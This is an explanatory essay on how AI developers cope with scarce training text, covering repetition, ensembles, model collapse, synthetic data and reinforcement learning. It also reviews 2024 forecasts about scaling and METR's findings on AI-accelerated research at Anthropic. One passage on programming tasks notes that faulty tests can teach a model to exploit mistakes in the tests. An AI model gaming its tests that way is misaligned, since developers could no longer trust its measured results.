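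Kim and colleagues also trained ensembles, in which several models are trained separately on the same text and their predictions are averaged. Each model makes somewhat different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. They estimate that with unlimited compute the factor would be 5.17, but that figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

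Running several models for every answer takes a lot of computing power, so the researchers also trained one small model on a mix of the original text and text written by an ensemble of eight models. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the computing power to run.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, worked out how to adjust these settings as models grow. On 100 million tokens, an earlier method reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ FLOP and got worse with more compute. Their method reached 3.27 with the same compute and fell below 3.20 with ten times as much. Another method hides some of the input tokens during part of the training, so that the model can't rely on recognising a passage. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*,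 estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, even for models already trained with strong weight decay.

None of these experiments shows what would happen with tens of trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion. In their experiments with 200 million tokens, the largest model had 140 times as many parameters as the efficient rule gives for that much text. For the 50 trillion useful tokens that Nesov assumed, the same ratio would require a model with 350 trillion parameters. Training it for eight passes over the text would take about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 40,000 times GPT-4's compute. Companies could use the parts of the recipe that need less compute, but they can't get close to the full gain on general web text.

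The methods are more practical for small, specialised collections. Kim and colleagues trained an existing model further on mathematics and got better results from 4 billion tokens than from the full collection of 73 billion. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they improved the batch size for the small collection but kept the old setting for the large one. Still, most of the improvement over ordinary training on 4 billion tokens came from repetition and ensembles.

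### Does training on AI-written text ruin models?

Kim and colleagues' small model improved by training partly on text from other models. This may surprise the many people who had read that AI-written text makes models get much worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave that warning in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature.

Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when each model learns from text written by the one before it. Suppose an expression appears in one sentence out of a thousand, and a model writes a thousand sentences for its successor. The expression has a 37% chance of never appearing. The successor would then have no example to learn from and probably wouldn't use the expression either. As rare expressions disappear, the text becomes more uniform with each generation. Errors in training add to the problem. The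 researchers call this process model collapse, and they proved that in simple mathematical models all variety eventually disappears.

Their language experiment had milder results. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models got worse but did not become useless. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original text, they got only slightly worse.

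Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data. They trained several generations of small models on children's stories. The loss rose when they replaced the earlier text with each generation's output, but stayed the same or fell when they added the output to the earlier text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tested repeated copying rather than the difference between human and machine writing.

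They also proved the result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If each generation replaces the data, its errors add up at full strength. If the data accumulate, generation i contributes only 1/i² as much error as the first, because its text is diluted by everything that came before. This table shows the error relative to the first model's:

| What happens to the old data | Generation 10 | After many generations |
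|---|---|---|
| New text replaces it | 10 | Grows without limit |
| A growing amount of new text replaces it | about 2.9 | Grows slowly without limit |
| It stays, and new text is added | at most 1.55 | At most 1.64 |

The last limit is π²/6, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + .... *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) develops the theory further.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It finds that synthetic data does harm even when mixed with real data, unless its share shrinks toward zero, and that the harm is generally greater for larger models when the synthetic data differs a lot from the real data. But its main comparison keeps the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. A company with no more real text to add must instead decide whether training on real and synthetic text together is better than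 training on the real text alone.

Researchers have also used "collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows forever. They argue that the catastrophic versions depend on unrealistic assumptions, particularly that developers delete all their old data, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously. Schaeffer helped write the Gerstgrasser paper, so this review isn't independent. Its main point still holds, because an experiment that discards all human text is weak evidence about companies that keep it.

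### What synthetic text can add

Avoiding collapse only means that synthetic text does no lasting harm. For it to improve a model, someone has to select, check or rewrite it so that it is more useful than a random sample of the model's writing.

Microsoft has trained some of its Phi models mostly on synthetic text. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) described phi-1.5, which was trained on about 27 billion tokens, all but 6 billion of them synthetic. Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) report that most of this training data was synthetic. They produced about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text, so the model must have seen much of it many times.

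Microsoft started with human-written passages from web pages, books and code, then had a model turn them into exercises, discussions and worked solutions. The model then criticised and revised its own output, and programs ran the code to check that it worked. A model also wrote several answers to each question collected from the web. Microsoft discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if none did.

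Phi-4 learned partly from text written by the much larger GPT-4o, yet it did better than GPT-4o on some tests:

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 80.4% | 74.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 63.0% | 84.8% |
| Factual knowledge (SimpleQA) | 3.0% | 39.4% |

Phi-4 also did well on mathematics contests held after Microsoft had collected its training data, so leaked questions don't explain its mathematics results. Its factual knowledge was very poor. Its small size probably explains much of this, since the other small models in Microsoft's comparison also scored below 10% on factual knowledge. But writing more exercises about a subject doesn't add facts missing from both the source text and the model that writes them.

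The method used to train Phi-4 gets more use out of good human text but still depends on having it. Abdin and colleagues found that human-written questions worked substantially better than synthetic ones, and that small errors in the source text could seriously damage the synthetic text made from it.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested synthetic text more systematically by training over 1,000 models. Models with a large data budget reached the same loss five to ten times faster when trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones than when trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages was no better than training on ordinary pages, and training only on synthetic textbooks was worse. A more capable model didn't necessarily write better training text than one with about 8 billion parameters.

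The fivefold to tenfold figure probably overstates what a leading company would gain. The ordinary pages were an unfiltered sample of the web, so rephrasing them also cleaned up bad writing, which companies can do by filtering instead. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, and the benefit seemed to shrink as models grew.

Rephrasing text can also make repeating it more useful. While developing its Kimi K2 model in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared ten passes over the same factual text with one pass over ten different rewrites of it. The rewrites raised the score on SimpleQA from about 24% to 29%. They added no new facts, but the model learned more of the existing facts when they were worded in different ways.

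### Training on problems instead of text

Reinforcement learning needs only problems and a way to grade the model's attempts, not finished text to imitate. A small set of problems can therefore provide a lot of training. With 10,000 problems, 16 attempts at each and 20 passes through the set, a company gets 3.2 million graded attempts. At 5,000 tokens per attempt, the model writes 16 billion tokens of reasoning. Another attempt at a problem can be new to the model, unlike another pass over a web page, because the model has changed since its last attempt and makes different mistakes.

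This works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can grade millions of attempts without human review. Legal strategies and novels are harder to grade, because people are slow and other models can give high scores to writing that only looks good.

Even in mathematics, a fixed set of problems wears out. With the formula DeepSeek used for R1, a group of attempts teaches the model nothing if all of them are right or all of them are wrong, because none is better than the average. The chance that a group of 16 contains both depends on how often the model succeeds:

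| Success rate on the problem | Groups with both right and wrong answers | Information per attempt, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01 bits |
| 1% | 15% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 81% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | almost 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 81% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 15% | 0.08 bits |

A company therefore needs problems that its current model solves some of the time, and it needs harder ones as the model improves, because the difficulty of a given mathematics problem is fixed. AlphaGo Zero, which Amodei cited as a precedent, avoided this need because it played against itself, so its opponent improved at the same rate.

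Good programming tasks are especially laborious to make. Each needs software that still runs, a clear request, and tests that accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one. Faulty tests like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench do more harm in training than in a benchmark, because they can teach the model to avoid correct solutions or to exploit mistakes in the tests.

The last column of the table leads to another objection, which the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about AI scaling, raised in 2025. A model may have to write thousands of tokens to receive a single mark of right or wrong, which contains at most one bit of information, whereas in pre-training every token provides a correction. At a loss of 1.8, each pre-training token contains about 2.6 bits on average, so 5,000 tokens contain about 13,000 bits. By this count, all 3.2 million graded attempts in the example provide at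 most 400 kilobytes of information. The computation needed per bit rises further as companies move to tasks that take a model hours.

The calculation is right, but the bits aren't equally useful. Most of the bits in web text concern word choice, spelling and other details that have little to do with solving a hard problem, whereas a grade shows directly whether the model's method worked. The s1 study, which produced strong reasoning from about 1,000 written examples, also suggests that a pre-trained model needs only a little information to start using abilities it gained in pre-training. The objection is stronger for skills that pre-training hasn't provided. If a model never solves a type of problem, it has no successful attempts to learn from, however much compute a company uses.

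### Pictures, licences and paid experts

Companies can also train on other kinds of data. In Muennighoff's experiments, mixing computer code into the training text helped about as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests of ordinary language. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that images, audio and video might triple the data available for training. That would support about nine times as much compute, or roughly a year and a half of growth if compute grows fourfold a year. But tokens from different kinds of data may not be interchangeable. Video, for example, could teach a model a lot about how objects move but very little about how to prove a theorem.

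Developers can also buy access to recent or well-edited writing that crawlers might not be allowed to collect. Phi-4 was trained partly on licensed books, and Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Such deals add few tokens compared with the total on the web.

Paying experts makes the most sense where a small amount of data is enough. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied training on long written-out solutions and found that, for the same number of training steps, repeating a small set many times could work better than going through a larger set once. In one comparison, repeating 200 examples also made the model forget less of its general knowledge. If sets that small are enough, a company could commission one for each of many fields.

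### Higher costs and uneven progress

Once companies run short of new text, the same improvement takes more compute. By Muennighoff's formula, a model must train on one set of text nearly 15 times to gain as much as it would from ten fresh sets, which is 47% more training. Chai and Xiong's results are less favourable. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, five passes over one set are worth three fresh sets and require 67% more compute. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) calculates that as data becomes more expensive, the best strategy is to buy less of it and repeat it more often.

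A model can also learn only so much from a fixed collection of text. Kim and colleagues estimated that a model trained on 200 million tokens could not get below a loss of 3.17 even with unlimited compute, though more text lowered that limit. Further progress needs information from other sources, such as a program that checks answers, an expert, or new events in the world. Scarcity would stop progress only if all of these ran out or became too expensive, and none of the experiments shows that happening. But most of the experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they can't show how well the substitutes for new text work at the largest scale.

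The substitutes also work better for some skills than others. A company can produce more practice in algebra or programming whenever it has the compute and suitable problems. It can't do the same for obscure historical facts or languages with few written records, which synthetic text is also most likely to lose. Judgement is hard to practise because grading it is expensive. A shortage of text should therefore make progress more uneven, with faster gains in subjects that programs can check. Benchmarks showed this pattern from 2024 onward, but that alone isn't evidence of a shortage. Even with plenty of text left, training on checkable problems was the cheapest way for companies to improve their models.

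## How did the predictions made in 2024 turn out?

Few of the predictions made around the reports of late 2024 are precise enough to score easily, and only one of Amodei's had a date. A fair way to test the rest is to compare what happened with what someone who believed them would have expected to see two years later.

| Who | Prediction | What would count as right | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
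| Gary Marcus | "Scaling is running out" | Frontier capability grows more slowly | Wrong, though a narrower version holds up better |
| Gary Marcus | "Price wars will keep revenue low" | Revenue stagnates | Wrong |
| Ilya Sutskever | Pre-training "will unquestionably end" | Leading companies stop relying on it for progress | Not so far |
| Sam Altman | "There is no wall" | Frontier capability grows at least as fast as before | Right |
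| Dario Amodei | Data will not become the limit | Models keep improving without running short of data | Right so far |
| Dario Amodei | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Undecided |
| Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor | Rapid but uneven gains from inference compute | Large gains on checkable problems, smaller ones elsewhere | Right |

### Growth since o1

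The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the main test of Marcus's first prediction and Altman's reply. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, at 167.

| Period | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 (March 2023 to December 2024) | 16.5 | about 9 |
| o1 to GPT-5 (December 2024 to August 2025) | 7.7 | about 11 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (August 2025 to September 2026) | 17 | about 16 |

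The frontier did not slow down after November 2024, and it probably sped up. Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds results, so scores from different editions can differ by a few tenths of a point, but that is too little to change this conclusion.

Altman's reply was too vague to earn him much credit, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later sounded less satisfied with progress. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. But he also promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", and he may have meant slow compared with OpenAI's hopes.

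### Marcus on scaling and money

According to Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, Marcus coined the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and argued in April 2024 that language models had reached diminishing returns. Epoch's best estimate is that the record began to rise faster that same month.

In February 2025 Marcus restated his case in Fortune (2025) and recalled Altman once mocking him: "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." His target in the article was narrower, "the pure scaling of data and compute". GPT-4.5 was a disappointing product, and the fastest gains came from reasoning training. Marcus was therefore largely right that making the same kind of model bigger would not be enough, but wrong about what would follow from that.

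In a November 2024 passage that Mind Matters reproduces, Marcus predicted that all the companies would end up in "more or less the same place" and that their models would become a commodity. The first part came true. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a shrinking gap between the top models and a shift in competition toward cost and reliability. But it also describes rapid improvement in 2025, so the companies were converging while their models improved.

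Revenue grew quickly, contrary to the prediction that it would stay low. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue can grow during a price war if usage rises faster than prices fall. For example, if the price drops to a fifth and customers use 25 times as much, revenue rises fivefold.

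Marcus also warned that the financial bubble might burst quickly. Two years later, Anthropic was preparing what AP said could be the biggest initial public offering ever. He may still be right that profits will be elusive, since revenue growth alone doesn't show that a company makes money. In early 2025, Marcus judged his own predictions mostly right, but conceded that he hadn't anticipated how well Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports, might work.

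### Sutskever, Amodei and the supply of data

OpenAI was still working on pre-training two years after Sutskever's talk. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November 2026, and according to Infobae, one of the researchers who pre-trained it said his main idea worked well only after Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, suggested a change. Sutskever had predicted the end of pre-training "as we know it". He could claim this has happened if companies now rely heavily on repeated or synthetic text, and he gave no date, so nobody can prove him wrong yet. The move to reinforcement learning fits his milder remark to Reuters about scaling "the right thing".

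Amodei's prediction that training data would not limit progress has held up so far. When METR examined Anthropic's internal data in late 2026, it saw no evidence that a shortage of training data would significantly hold the company back over the next 12 months.

His other prediction is much bolder. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and cited an essay by Amodei. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition, which includes intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines". AI has come closest to this in mathematics. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that one of Anthropic's mathematicians claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. But OpenAI's researchers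 still thought they were better than their agents at choosing what to investigate and at judging code, data and scientific writing. Nobody has shown that an AI has Nobel-level ability across most disciplines, and only a few months of the forecast period remain.

### Uneven gains, as predicted

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor made the most accurate predictions. The success rates in OpenAI's November 2026 report on AI-assisted research, "The jagged frontier", vary by task about as much as they expected. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives two of these rates: agents succeeded at 72% of tasks that involved answering technical questions, but only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and testing models.

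This was a fairly safe prediction, because o1's results were already uneven when they made it. Their broader claim that better models have very little immediate effect on usefulness held up less well. Customers were soon paying several times as much each year. OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. AI company employees aren't typical users, but those are large sacrifices.

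### GPT-5 and the second round of slowdown claims

GPT-5's release in August 2025 started the argument again. Wildeford's *GPT-5* called the model "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". In his account, GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning models o1 and o3 had each shocked people, while most other releases had been incremental. On the ECI, GPT-5 was 24 points above GPT-4, which was released about two and a half years earlier. That was a bigger gain than the one from GPT-4 to o1. But paying customers had already received much of it through o1 and o3, so GPT-5 looked like a small improvement on models released a few months before.

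In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculated that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Progress had therefore been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. But he thought the data also fitted a one-time jump from o3, followed by a return to roughly the old pace.

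He had expected more progress, and at the start of 2025 he thought it plausible that companies would scale up reinforcement learning successfully enough for models to reach eight-hour time horizons by August. Companies did scale it up, but no very large jump followed, and pre-training seemed to be bringing weaker returns than before. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. When a reader asked whether he was reading too much into one model, he replied that GPT-5 was mainly an occasion to write up the year's evidence.

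Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. That now looks too slow, because the tenfold yearly growth in *METR Time Horizons* means a doubling every 110 days. The comparison is imperfect because part of that growth came before his forecast, and the essay also predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. But according to Zvi, Greenblatt underestimated 2026 as well, expecting AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

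### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a much higher estimate for one company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, four METR researchers had examined Anthropic's internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering the other evidence, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled.

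METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that number very uncertain. Other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. The models were mostly helping researchers rather than replacing them. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

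Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace. She works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the unredacted report. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more compute. Suppose each contributes one unit a year. To double the total from two to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times the old rate.
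2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from the compute for their experiments. If both matter equally and compute doesn't grow faster, the work must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner at the faster pace, so by now the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff reported something similar in informal Slack polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. But METR regarded those polls as very weak evidence, so they add little support. METR (2026) had made similar objections in May to a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, citing its sample size and the framing of its questions.

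### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a road map" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders have to take METR's interpretation largely on trust. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it depends on them for access. Mother Jones reports that one co-author declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

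METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That makes it harder to see the finding as Anthropic's own publicity, although the company was also about to sell shares and investors may like to hear that its models are improving faster.

The result depends partly on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, and adding the newest models raised it to 1.9. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude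 Mythos in early 2026, without speeding up lastingly. He thinks the internal models rule that out.

Growing delays between training and release can also make AI progress look slower than it is. If a company releases models two months after training at the start of a year but five months after training at the end, the public sees only nine months of progress that year.

### Doubts about the acceleration

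Anthropic's acceleration doesn't mean the whole frontier was moving twice as fast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam accepts that Anthropic sped up but attributes much of this to the company catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR itself said that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually low, and that an index built on easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement. But it also thought further automation could speed up progress even more.

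OpenAI's figures show a much smaller speedup. According to the iXBT article, the company's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 1.17 times Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. It is also close to the rate for OpenAI's public models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so including unreleased models doesn't reveal a doubling in the company's rate of progress.

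Even a real doubling wouldn't show that AI progress can sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published six weeks before METR's report, Naam (2026) estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model of such a loop, each gain leads to another gain r times as large, and the process sustains itself only if r is at least 1. Naam's estimate therefore implies an r between 0.1 and 0.2. A 10-point gain would then lead to another one or two points, then a fraction of a point, for a total of 11 to 12.5 points.

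Naam's estimate and METR's finding could both be right, because AI tools can give a company a lasting boost without each boost leading to a bigger one. But Naam titled one section of his September article "We're Not Seeing Signs of Acceleration", and METR's report is evidence against that for at least one company. Naam had warned that he might be wrong, since forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

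### How much should a report of a slowdown change a forecast?

That depends on how much more often such reports appear before a real slowdown than at other times. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that progress will slow sharply in the coming year, and then reads that several new models have disappointed their makers. If such reports appear before 60% of slowdowns but also in 40% of other years, the probability rises only to 27%:

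(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.27

If they appeared in only 10% of other years, it would rise to 60%. These percentages are invented, because the record is too short to estimate real ones. There have been two prominent rounds of slowdown claims since GPT-4, in November 2024 and August 2025, and frontier capability kept growing after both. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for very small samples, would give the next round a one-in-four chance of being right. That estimate treats the two rounds as independent, although both centred on an OpenAI model that fell short of very high expectations.

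The people quoted in these arguments often had reasons to say the same thing whatever the facts were. Marcus had been saying since before GPT-4 that AI was hitting a wall, and the head of OpenAI was unlikely to agree even if it was. A statement that someone would have made either way shouldn't change a forecast. Reports of acceleration deserve the same caution when they come from companies raising money.

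Greenblatt had measured doubling times and a record of what he had expected, which is much better evidence than an anonymous quotation, and he still only cut his odds for 2029 roughly in half. So far even that change seems to have been in the wrong direction, though 2029 is some way off. An article with unnamed sources and no figures should usually change a forecast less. It would deserve more weight if it showed that a finished model's loss was well above what its developer had predicted, or if several companies independently reported such a result. A quiet period at the frontier is weaker evidence, since anyone who had extrapolated from the year after GPT-4 would have badly underestimated progress in 2024.
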